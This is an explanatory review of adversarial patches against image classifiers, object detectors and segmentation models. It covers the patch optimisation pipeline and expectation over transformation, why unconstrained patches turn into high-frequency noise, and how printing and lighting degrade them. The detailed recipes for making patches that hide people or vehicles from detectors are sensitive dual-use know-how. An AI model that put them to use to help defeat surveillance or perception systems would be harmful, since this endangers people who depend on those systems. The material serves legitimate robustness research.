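# Printability and high-frequency noise in adversarial patches

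## What is an adversarial patch, and what does its optimisation ask for?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, often a square or a disc, whose content an attacker has optimised so that a vision model fails when the region appears in the scene. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker or poster and put it in front of a camera. Patches matter for security because an attacker can use them against a system, such as a surveillance network, without access to its computers or image files. Most work on patches targets image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Some studies attack segmentation models, which label every pixel.

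A patch optimised only for the attack tends to come out as fine, clashing noise, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. The problem starts with the optimisation, which puts few constraints on the patch, though ink and optics also contribute.

### From a faint perturbation to a patch

Patches grew out of an older kind of attack that changes every pixel of an image by a very small amount. The stock example, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after a change too faint to notice. The recipe takes one line:

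$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The attacker changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. The resulting change is specific to that image, and the attacker has to edit the image file to apply it.

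Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed the limit on how much a pixel may change but confined the changes to one small region, which they replaced completely. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table, the model classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had made the sticker without using any information about that table or banana. As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into test images, and it was far less effective.

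They believe the patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. A classifier must choose one label for a picture that may contain several things, so, in their view, training teaches it to pick out the most salient one. They did not test this explanation directly.

### One step of the optimisation

According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025), most pipelines for making patches still resemble the one in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which was built to hide people from a detector. The patch is a small image file. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) uses one of 256 × 256 texels, where a texel is a pixel of the patch file rather than of the camera image. Each texel holds a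 red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the patch consists of 196,608 numbers, which all start out random. The attacker freezes the model's weights, so only these numbers change.

A step begins with pasting. The attacker takes an image from a training set, rotates and rescales the patch at random, and lays it over the target. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put patches on the roofs of vehicles seen from above. Without the parts that model printing, their pasting formula is

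$$x' = (1-\alpha)\odot x + \alpha\odot T(p)$$

where $p$ is the patch, $T(p)$ the patch after rotation and rescaling, and $\alpha$ a mask that is 1 inside the patch, 0 outside it and something in between along the edge. The sign $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

The attacker then runs the model on $x'$ and turns its output into a single number, the attack loss, which is low when the attack works. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, carries the derivative of that number back through the model to the pixels of $x'$, and from there through the pasting to the patch. For any one draw, rotating and resizing mix the texels in fixed proportions, so $T(p)$ amounts to multiplying the patch by a matrix $M$, and the chain rule gives

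$$\nabla_p \mathcal{L} = M^{\top}\big(\alpha\odot\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}\big)$$

Each texel's gradient is the sum of the gradients at the image pixels it helped to colour, weighted by its share in each pixel. Pixels outside the mask contribute nothing to this sum.

Last come the update and the clipping:

$$p \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p - \eta\,\nabla_p\mathcal{L}\big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each move. Bayer and colleagues start at 0.01 with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that a value typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at a time. A move of 0.01 is two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They make 150 passes through the training set and cut the rate tenfold after every 50. Clipping sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. This keeps the patch a valid image file and is the only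 restriction in the plain method.

### The loss for a classifier and for a detector

For a classifier, Brown and colleagues wrote the whole aim as

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ applies transformation $t$ to patch $p$ and pastes the result into image $x$ at location $l$. The label $\hat y$ is the one the attacker wants, "toaster" in the demonstration, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, transformations and locations. Negating the objective gives a loss to minimise, as in the step above. This attack is targeted because the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker can just lower the probability of the correct one.

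A detector has no single label to attack. YOLOv2, the detector in the experiments of Thys and colleagues, lays a grid over the image that is 32 times coarser than the image itself and makes five predictions in every cell, so an input of 416 × 416 pixels yields 845 candidate boxes. Each box comes with an objectness score, the detector's confidence that the box contains an object of any kind, and with separate scores for the possible classes. The usual loss is the highest objectness score in the image:

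$$\hat p = \arg\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\max_i\ s_i\big(A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

where $s_i$ is the objectness of box $i$. In any one image the gradient flows through the top-scoring box alone. Once that score has fallen far enough another box is the highest, and the next steps work on that one.

Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the score for the class "person", and the product of that score and the objectness score. Of the people the detector found in unpatched images, it still found 78% with the class-score patch, 39% with the product patch and 26% with the objectness patch. One of the product patches looked like a teddy bear, which is another class in the detector's training data. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) still uses maximum objectness as the attack term against the later YOLOv3. But YOLOv10 has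 no objectness score, so Bayer and colleagues minimise its confidence in the class "person" instead.

### Universal patches and expectation over transformation

Both formulas average over images, so the optimisation produces a universal patch, one patch that works on many images. *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition, tests this in the usual way, by optimising a patch on a training set and then applying the same patch to images not used in the optimisation.

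A single patch optimised to work across many images is much weaker than one optimised for a particular image. Shrestha and colleagues took 24 aerial frames and optimised a separate patch for each, with no limits on colour or smoothness. The segmentation model SegFormer-B0 failed on all 24, and the patches erased 47% of the vehicle pixels they did not cover. A single unconstrained patch, optimised over 855 training examples, made the model fail on 14 of the 24 and erased 6.5% of the uncovered vehicle pixels. Nobody can print a new patch for every video frame, so the per-frame results show an upper limit on the attack's strength, not a realistic threat. Captions on pictures of spectacular failures do not always make clear which kind of patch was used.

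The average over transformations has a name of its own, expectation over transformation or EOT. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it after others had found that faint perturbations often stopped working when the camera angle changed. The attacker picks a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of changes the patch might undergo and minimises the average loss over it, which in practice means over a handful of fresh random draws at every step:

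$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(t(p))\big]\;\approx\;\min_p\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(t_k(p))$$

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. Their version also penalised changes to the object's original appearance, which the basic patch attack does not do. EOT is now the standard pipeline for physical attacks, according to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026). Bayer and colleagues, for instance, jitter the colours, rotate the patch by up to 30 degrees either way, tilt it in perspective and resize it to between 30% and 60% of the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

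The method optimises a patch only for the transformations in $\mathcal{T}$. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can model every physical effect, so they optimised over an approximation and checked that the result still worked in photographs. The choice of $\mathcal{T}$ also affects how the finished pattern looks.

### Access to the model and the counting of successes

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can use the target model's parameters and gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It says the main reason to study such attacks is to show defenders the worst case. An attacker without this access can optimise a patch against other models and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tried this by optimising one patch on four classifiers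 and testing it on a fifth.

In a digital attack the researcher pastes the patch into the image file, whereas in a physical attack someone prints, displays or projects the patch and captures it with a camera. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that a digital test takes place under the same ideal conditions as the optimisation, while a printed patch is also affected by the printer's colour errors, device noise, and the lighting, rotation and occlusion in the scene. Even the ranking of attacks can differ between the two settings. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car, and found that the strips did better in the image file but the roof patch did better outdoors.

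The commonest measure of strength is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{cases in } \mathcal{A} \text{ where the model fails under attack}}{\text{all cases in } \mathcal{A}}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the cases that the model handled correctly without the attack. A detector that missed the car to begin with cannot count as fooled. If $\mathcal{A}$ is empty, Shrestha and colleagues report the rate as undefined and never as zero.

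A raw ASR still overstates the effect of a patch's optimised pattern, because any object stuck on a car hides part of the car. Testing an unoptimised object of the same size shows how much of the ASR comes from covering the car. On Shrestha and colleagues' full test set, the unconstrained universal patch reached an ASR of 26.5% against SegFormer-B0 and a plain grey square reached 8.2%, so covering the roof would account for nearly a third of the patch's ASR. Thys and colleagues had already seen the same effect with people, when a patch of random noise reduced the share detected to 87%. Comparisons between papers also need some care, since many report a different measure. Woo and Lee report the average fall in objectness, and Bayer and colleagues report the detector's average precision.

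### Fine detail, colour and the gaps in the objective

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour changes across an image. If a patch 256 texels wide is filled with alternating black and white vertical stripes, each 64 texels wide, it holds two black-and-white pairs, or cycles, which is a low frequency. Stripes 8 texels wide give 16 cycles. Stripes one texel wide give 128, the highest frequency the file can hold. On a print 40 cm across, about the size Thys and colleagues used, each one-texel stripe would be roughly 1.6 mm wide. Any image is a sum of smooth stripe patterns of many widths, directions and strengths. Broad stripes dominate in most photographs, while noise contains many narrow ones.

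*Colour gamut*, an entry in the vocabulary of the International Commission on Illumination (CIE), defines a gamut as the set of colours that a particular output device and medium can create. A vivid green on a screen may lie outside the gamut of an office printer on plain paper, in which case the printer prints a duller green instead.

The plain objective doesn't measure whether a patch is smooth or printable. It has no term that compares a texel with its neighbours, and it depends on the patch only through the model's output. Two patches that produce the same scores therefore have the same loss, even if one consists of a few flat areas of colour and the other changes at every texel. Clipping allows every combination of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and Shrestha and colleagues point out that a patch optimised over that whole range will generally contain colours no printer can reproduce.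 The objective accounts for the camera only to the extent that the transformations include its effects.

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues penalised roughness and unprintable colours when they made adversarial eyeglass frames. Brown and colleagues later made a printed patch without these penalties. It had some effect on a phone app for image recognition, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, and they suspected this was because they had not accounted for printability. In 2025, Bagley and colleagues described it as well known that minimising the attack loss alone produces patches that are hard to fabricate or that fail under real viewing conditions.

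## Why does optimising only for the attack produce noise?

The attack-only objective allows noise and smooth patterns equally, so something else must favour noise. Possible causes are the number of values that can vary freely, the rule that updates them, the architecture of the model under attack, and the features the model learned in training. Most of the evidence comes from studies of faint perturbations across whole images, and not all of it applies to patches.

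"Noise" is only a rough description of patches optimised only for the attack, which have strong blobs of colour as well as pixel-level static. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) made five patches against the detector Faster R-CNN, each from a different random seed, and compared them with 16 crops from ordinary photographs. They used a wavelet transform, which measures contrast at a series of scales. The first level compares neighbouring pixels, the second compares neighbouring blocks two pixels wide, and the block width doubles at each further level. The patches had significantly more contrast than the crops at the first five levels, up to blocks 16 pixels wide, and about the same at the sixth. An explanation that covers only the finest detail therefore leaves out much of the pattern.

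### Free values and irregular weights

A linear model shows what an optimiser does with the freedom to set each of a patch's 196,608 values separately. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the patch's values, with weights $w_i$, and the attacker wants to raise it by changing each value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i=\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|,\qquad\text{reached at}\quad \delta_i=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$$

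The best change matches the sign of every weight. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) applies the same result to real networks, where the gradient replaces the weights and it holds for small steps.

Clipping is the only limit on a patch's colour values, so in the linear model the best value is 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The red, green and blue channels of each texel are then either fully on or fully off, which allows only eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. Real networks aren't linear and real patches contain colours in between, but the example suggests why the colours clash.

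Suppose four neighbouring texels, in one colour channel, have weights 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.4. The best pattern is on, off, on, off, which scores 0.5 and is as fine as the file allows. If the texels have to match in pairs, the best pattern is on, on, off, off, which scores only 0.1. If all four must have the same value, the score is always 0 because the weights cancel. If the weights are instead 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the best free pattern is already on, on, off, off, so forcing the texels into pairs doesn't lower the score. The irregularity in a pattern comes from the weights, which the optimiser can copy exactly when it is free to set each texel separately.

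Where the weights are irregular, the advantage of matching them grows with the size of the patch. Suppose there are 196,608 weights of equal size with independent random signs. A change that follows every sign adds up the sizes of all the weights. With a uniform change of the same strength, the positive and negative weights largely cancel, typically leaving about 443 (the square root of 196,608) times the size of one weight. The change that follows the signs therefore moves the score roughly 443 times as far. Neighbouring weights in a real network are not independent, so the actual advantage should be smaller.

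There are also more high frequencies than low ones. If "low" means the lowest eighth in each direction, only one frequency component in 64 is low, and a pattern that spreads its energy evenly over all components puts more than 98% of it into finer detail. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) reports a nearly even spread in perturbations made with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a limit. The 5,000 clean images used for comparison had their energy concentrated at low frequencies. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) similarly argue that the large search space contains many solutions and that search algorithms almost always end up at high-frequency ones.

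Some of the noise may be left over from a random starting pattern. Gradient descent changes the patch only in ways that affect the loss, and much of a random pattern has no effect on it. For example, if the attacker pastes a patch 256 texels wide into an image at a width of 64 pixels, and the resizing averages the texels, each image pixel combines 16 texels. Those texels receive the same gradient, so they change together, and the random differences between them remain until clipping removes them. An attacker could check how much this matters by starting from flat grey.

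High-frequency noise also appears when images are optimised for purposes other than an attack. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started from random noise and optimised whole images to activate chosen neurons in the classifier GoogLeNet, to see what those neurons detect. Without constraints, the images filled with high-frequency patterns, even when the learning rate was carefully tuned. Longer runs tended to bring out some of what the neuron detects, but the noise still dominated. They did not fully understand why, but suspected that the network's architecture was involved.

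### The sign in the update rule

Many attacks on whole images follow only the sign of the gradient, as in the panda example. Maiya and colleagues point out that taking the sign moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. While building attacks limited to chosen frequencies, they filtered the gradient, took its sign, and found that the result contained other frequencies too. When they instead rescaled the whole gradient by its length, the result stayed within the chosen frequencies.

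A smooth wave shows the reason. Its sign is +1 wherever the wave is positive and −1 wherever it is negative, so the gentle slopes turn into hard edges:

$$\operatorname{sign}(\sin x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\Big(\sin x+\tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x+\tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x+\cdots\Big)$$

If the gradient varies across the image as a sine wave, taking its sign leaves about 81% of the energy at the original frequency and moves the other 19% to three times that frequency, five times, and so on. Taking the sign also discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with almost no influence changes as much as the most important one, and faint irregularities in the gradient reach the image at full strength.

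Taking the sign of the gradient is probably not the main cause. Maiya and colleagues repeated their measurements with an attack that limits the overall length of the perturbation and doesn't take the sign, and the frequencies it used showed the same pattern across datasets. Patch attacks also don't always use the sign alone. Bayer and colleagues use the AdamW optimiser, whose first step is almost identical to a sign step. After that, AdamW divides a running average of each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weak but consistent gradient moves a texel nearly as fast as a strong one. Clipping also creates hard edges when neighbouring texels reach 0 and 1. Maiya and colleagues did not test patches, so it is still unclear how much the update rule adds to a patch's noise.

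### Strided convolution and pooling

Convolutional networks process an image by sliding a small grid of weights, the kernel, across it in steps of a fixed size, the stride. With a kernel three pixels wide and a stride of two, every other pixel along a row falls inside two windows, and the pixels between fall inside only one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels lie in four windows and others in one. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the windows that contain it. Some pixels therefore receive four times as many contributions as others because of their position alone, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern.

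In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced checkerboards in computer-generated images to this uneven overlap and noted that backpropagation through any convolutional layer also performs deconvolution. A network could in principle learn weights that even out the overlap, but in their experience networks struggle to do so. Odena et al. thought that concentrating the gradient on a few pixels might make adversarial examples worse, but had not investigated this.

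Pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, add to the effect. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, often 2 × 2. During backpropagation, the position that held that value receives the whole gradient and the other three receive none. Average pooling gives each of the four positions a quarter of the gradient.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested this by changing the architecture. They wanted to know why maps that use gradients to explain a classifier's decisions were so noisy. In the classifier ResNet50, high-frequency power in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. It was clearly lower in a version with average pooling, though some remained, which they thought might come from striding. An untrained ResNet50 showed much the same profile as the trained one, which is good evidence that the architecture alone can make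 a gradient noisy. The older network VGG16 gave similar results. Reducing the stride of its max pooling from 2 to 1 also reduced the high frequencies, while raising it to 4 made little difference.

Much of this fine detail in the gradient also adds little to predictions of how a model's output will respond to a change in the image. When Muzellec and colleagues used gradients to make such predictions, removing the high frequencies barely increased the error, whereas zeroing or shuffling the gradient increased it much more. An optimiser follows the full gradient, so it may give the patch detail that contributes little to the attack.

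The checkerboard should be weaker in a patch optimised with EOT than in one optimised at a fixed position, because a pattern tied to the network's pixel grid lands on different texels at every draw. Odena and colleagues describe the same remedy in DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in a picture. DeepDream shifts the image by a different offset at each step, which cancels some of the checkerboard.

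### What the model has learned

Retraining the same network can change the frequencies of its adversarial perturbations, so the architecture alone does not determine them. Adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, shifts the perturbations towards coarser patterns.

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, wanted perturbations that would survive JPEG compression, which mainly weakens high frequencies. They trained one model on ImageNet in the ordinary way and another with adversarial training, and found that the perturbations from the adversarially trained model had more energy at low frequencies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar shift in the average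 spectra of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images (32 × 32 pixels). Adversarial examples made against the ordinary model had a marked excess of high frequencies over the clean images. Those made against the adversarially trained model had a smaller excess and more energy at low and middle frequencies.

Muzellec and colleagues' result on an untrained network is consistent with this, because they measured raw gradients, whereas the two studies of adversarial training measured finished perturbations. The architecture can add noise to every gradient while training determines which patterns the gradients consistently reinforce from step to step.

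Chen and colleagues also compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and use self-attention to relate the tiles to one another. They passed ordinary adversarial examples through a filter that let in progressively higher frequencies. For the convolutional networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40% as the images became sharper, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation came through. The transformers' accuracy began to fall sooner, at low and middle frequencies. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises a possible explanation from earlier researchers, who argue that self-attention weakens fine detail from layer to layer. Muzellec and colleagues add that transformers have smoother gradients because they lack max pooling.

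However, the type of network doesn't fully determine which frequencies an attack uses. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compares attacks on two groups of AI-generated image detectors: convolutional networks and detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The attacks' spectra differed strongly between the two groups, but attacks on one convolutional detector were concentrated at low frequencies, unlike those on the other convolutional detectors.

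The training data also matter. Maiya and colleagues restricted attacks to one of 64 frequencies at a time and measured how far each attack lowered the accuracy of models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 model was most vulnerable at high frequencies, while the ImageNet and TinyImageNet models were already vulnerable at low and middle frequencies. They found the same difference when they measured which frequencies of the perturbation most affected the output, and it held for both ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and for resized images.

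Another of their experiments suggests why. They trained models on images after removing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 model can evidently classify images well using fine detail, and a model that relies on fine detail can be attacked through it. They argue that the belief that adversarial examples are a high-frequency phenomenon came largely from experiments on CIFAR-10.

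Chen and colleagues found middle and high frequencies decisive for convolutional networks on TinyImageNet too, which seems to conflict with Maiya and colleagues' results. But Chen and colleagues filtered perturbations that an unrestricted attack had already made, which shows where such an attack concentrates its changes. Maiya and colleagues restricted the attack to one frequency at a time to see where it could succeed. An attack may well use high frequencies on a model that low frequencies would also have fooled.

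### Attacks without the high frequencies

Guo and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when it can't use fine detail. They restricted the perturbation to low frequencies using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of striped patterns. At each step, they transformed the gradient and kept only its lowest frequencies in each direction. The attack was white-box and searched for the smallest change that would alter the label given by a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

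| Frequencies kept in each direction | Free values | Success rate | Mean squared change, relative to the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56% | 5.6 |

The attack still succeeded every time with one sixty-fourth of the free values. It had to change a typical pixel about 1.6 times as much, but the change was still imperceptible. The success rate collapsed only when the number of free values was cut to 147.

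Low frequencies helped even when the attacker could not see the gradient. Guo and colleagues tried the boundary attack, which starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original by trial and error, using only the model's answers. The ordinary version needed a median of 4,020 queries, and the low-frequency version needed 1,128. Random changes also fooled the classifier more often when they were smooth, and most often when they used only the lowest eighth of the frequencies. When Guo and colleagues applied JPEG compression to images before the model classified them, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress, but the low-frequency one still worked.

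These gains might have come from the smaller search space and not from the low frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by comparing four masks that kept the same number of frequencies: the lowest, the middle ones, the highest, or a random selection. They attacked 1,000 test images, each 299 pixels wide, and kept between 1% and 73% of the frequency components. The low-frequency mask always beat the other three, so the smaller search space alone can't explain the gains.

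Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies weakened the white-box attack against NasNetLarge, a classifier with no defences, and didn't help perturbations transfer between undefended models. The clear gains came against adversarially trained models, especially those with an added step that cleans up the input. Sharma and colleagues concluded that those defences mostly resisted high-frequency perturbations and left the models nearly as vulnerable to low-frequency ones as before.

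On CIFAR-10, restricting the frequencies only weakened the attack. Against an adversarially trained model, the white-box success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 frequencies in each direction to 37.0% with eight and 26.5% with four. The model misclassified 12.9% of the test images even without an attack, so the attack had little effect with four frequencies. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the images being too small to hold a rich range of frequencies.

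More recent models don't depend on a single frequency band either. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports PGD attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Over 400 samples, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones.

Together, these experiments show that high-frequency noise is one of several effective solutions. Against an undefended model, it is often the strongest for a given size of change, which helps explain why a white-box optimiser produces it. On large images, however, an attack can usually succeed without it.

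### From whole images to patches

The linear argument and the effects of striding and pooling apply directly to a patch, because its gradient comes through the same network. Guo's success rates apply less directly. A whole-image attacker who gives up fine detail can compensate by changing the image slightly more. A patch may already use the full range from black to full brightness, so its attacker would have to compensate with a larger patch. However, a patch doesn't have to be invisible, so the attacker can use far more contrast from the start.

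Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in a patch 256 texels wide would leave stripes no narrower than about 8 texels, or about 12 mm on a print 40 cm across. Finding out whether a patch that coarse still works requires tests on patches, including ones built with coarse structure from the start.

Maiya's results on datasets are encouraging for an attacker who wants a smoother patch. Object detectors usually learn from large photographs, which are much more like ImageNet's images than CIFAR-10's, so they may well be vulnerable at low and middle frequencies too. Experiments on classifiers don't establish this for detectors, but it fits the wavelet measurements of Zhang, Chang and colleagues, whose patches had excess contrast in fairly broad blocks as well as at the finest scale.

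The few direct tests on patches support this. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) describes a module that adjusts a patch's frequencies during optimisation, and reports that it makes patches more robust. In *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, a much heavier smoothness penalty cut the share of high frequencies by 98.7%, and the patches still worked. Woo and Lee even got stronger attacks with a moderate smoothness penalty than with none.

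That last result seems odd, because an optimiser without a penalty can also reach the smoother patch. If the smoother patch is better and the optimiser still doesn't find it, then some of the noise was not helping the attack. Either the search got stuck at a worse solution, or the noise fitted the training images too closely to work as well on new ones.

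## What do printing and photographing do to fine detail and colour?

The printer, paper, scene lighting, lens and sensor can all alter a patch before it reaches the model, as can the software that processes, compresses and resizes the photograph. Some of these steps mainly change colours, and others mainly remove fine detail. Both effects matter for a noisy patch because its pattern consists largely of strong colour differences between nearby pixels.

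### From file colours to ink

An image file describes each texel by amounts of red, green and blue light. A printer lays down cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, each of which absorbs part of the light. The textbook conversion sets the black ink first and then works out the others. For cyan it is

$$K = 1-\max(R,G,B),\qquad C=\frac{1-R-K}{1-K}$$

The same calculation gives magenta from green and yellow from blue. Pure red, for example, becomes full magenta and full yellow with no cyan or black.

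*Implementation Note 2* (2026), a technical note on computing such conversions, explains that this formula describes an ideal printer with pure inks that combine linearly. Real inks interact where they overlap, and the resulting colour depends on the paper and on which ink is printed first. Print shops therefore print a chart of known ink mixtures (one standard chart has 1,617 patches), measure the colours, and use a computer search to find the mixture that comes closest to each colour in the file. The chosen mixture also depends on how much black replaces the coloured inks and on the limit for total ink, which might be 300% when full layers of all four inks would total 400%.

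This step changes the pattern's colours but not its layout. If a texel's colour lies outside the gamut, the software moves it to the gamut's edge. On the printer that Shrestha and colleagues measured, the median difference between requested and printed colour was 14.4 ΔE00. ΔE00 (CIEDE2000) measures how different two colours look to a person, and a difference of 1 is barely visible. Two different vivid greens may become the same duller green, and if they were in neighbouring texels, the contrast between them disappears, however sharp the printer is.

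### Dots, ink spread and paper

Most desktop printers can't vary the strength of an ink from place to place. Sharma and Trussell (1997), in *Digital Color Imaging*, a survey of imaging science, explain that these printers use halftoning instead. They print tiny dots, vary how much of the paper the dots cover, and leave the eye to blend them. Three inks can produce eight colours at any one point, counting bare paper and all the overlaps, and four inks can produce sixteen. A model named after H. E. J. Neugebauer predicts the blended colour as an average of these, weighted by area:

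$$\bar r=\sum_i a_i\,r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of the area that colour $i$ covers and $r_i$ is the light it reflects. If cyan dots and magenta dots each cover half the paper at random, a quarter of the area is bare, a quarter cyan, a quarter magenta and a quarter blue, where the inks overlap.

A texel therefore needs room for several dots to show an in-between colour. Newspapers use a coarse pattern of about 85 rows of dots per inch, or one row every 0.3 mm. A 256-texel patch printed 40 cm across has 1.6 mm texels, each with room for five of these rows. Woo and Lee printed their roof patch of 200 × 160 texels at 1189 × 841 mm, so each texel was about 6 × 5 mm. Halftoning removes hardly any detail from prints of that size. If the 256-texel patch were printed as a sticker 5 cm wide, each texel would measure only 0.2 mm, and neighbouring texels would have to share newspaper-sized dots.

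Halftone dots also print or appear larger than intended. Hébert and Hersch (2010), who model how halftone prints reflect light, distinguish two causes. Mechanical dot gain comes from the printing, which leaves dots larger than intended, irregular in shape and uneven in thickness. Optical dot gain comes from light that enters the paper between the dots, scatters sideways and comes out under the ink, so each dot looks larger than it is. Sharma and Trussell wrote that a complete and accurate physical model of this scattering was still elusive, which is one reason printers rely on measured charts.

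Dot gain affects both colour and detail. If a texel meant to have 30% ink coverage prints as though it had 50%, its difference from a neighbour at 100% shrinks from 70 percentage points to 50, because the neighbour can't get any darker. A print shop can correct this in large flat areas by printing smaller dots, but this is harder at the border between two texels, where spreading ink and scattered light blur the edge.

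Imaging scientists measure this blur with the modulation transfer function (MTF), which is the contrast of a stripe pattern after a step divided by its contrast before, measured separately for each spatial frequency. Bonnier and Lindner (2010) use it to assess how well a printer reproduces detail, and they compare three ways of measuring it. One of the three comes from *Characterization of Printer MTF* (Jang and Allebach, 2006), which used test pages of smooth stripes to measure how the loss varies with the stripes' width, direction, contrast, average tone and colours. So a printer has no single resolution that an attacker could look up and design for. Paper also has an MTF, which *A Simple Method to Measure MTF of Paper* uses to quantify the sideways scatter of light.

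As long as each step acts roughly linearly, the losses multiply:

$$\text{MTF}_{\text{total}}(f)=\text{MTF}_{\text{printer}}(f)\times\text{MTF}_{\text{paper}}(f)\times\text{MTF}_{\text{lens}}(f)\times\text{MTF}_{\text{sensor}}(f)$$

If each of the four steps keeps 98% of the contrast of broad stripes, 92% remains at the end. If each keeps 80% of the contrast of fine stripes, only 41% remains.

### Gloss and lighting

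Glossy paper reflects some light like a mirror, which adds the same amount of whitish light to dark and bright texels. Suppose bare paper reflects 90% of the light and black ink 5%. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 0.89. If the gloss reflects another 10% of the light from both, the contrast falls to 0.74. Broad and fine patterns lose the same proportion of their contrast, so gloss washes out colour but doesn't blur the print.

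The colour of the lighting matters too. The value a camera records in one colour channel is

$$c=\int L(\lambda)\,r(\lambda)\,s(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $L$ is the light falling on the paper, $r$ the share the print reflects, $s$ the sensor's sensitivity and $\lambda$ the wavelength. Since each channel adds up all wavelengths into one number, two surfaces that reflect quite different spectra can look identical. Sharma and Trussell warn that such a match under one light usually fails under another, as with fabrics that match in the shop but not at home. An attacker who has matched the printed colours to the file under one lamp may therefore find them off under another.

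In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested how lighting affects a patch printed on ordinary paper. They placed the patch in an indoor scene with objects including a bottle, a cup and a plant, and ran the detector YOLOv3. With the camera's exposure time fixed, they brightened the room until the image began to clip, meaning that the sensor recorded its maximum value for everything above a certain brightness. Once clipping began, the detector's mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, was as high as it was without the patch. When they pasted the same patch into the image file instead, it kept its effect at every brightness they simulated.

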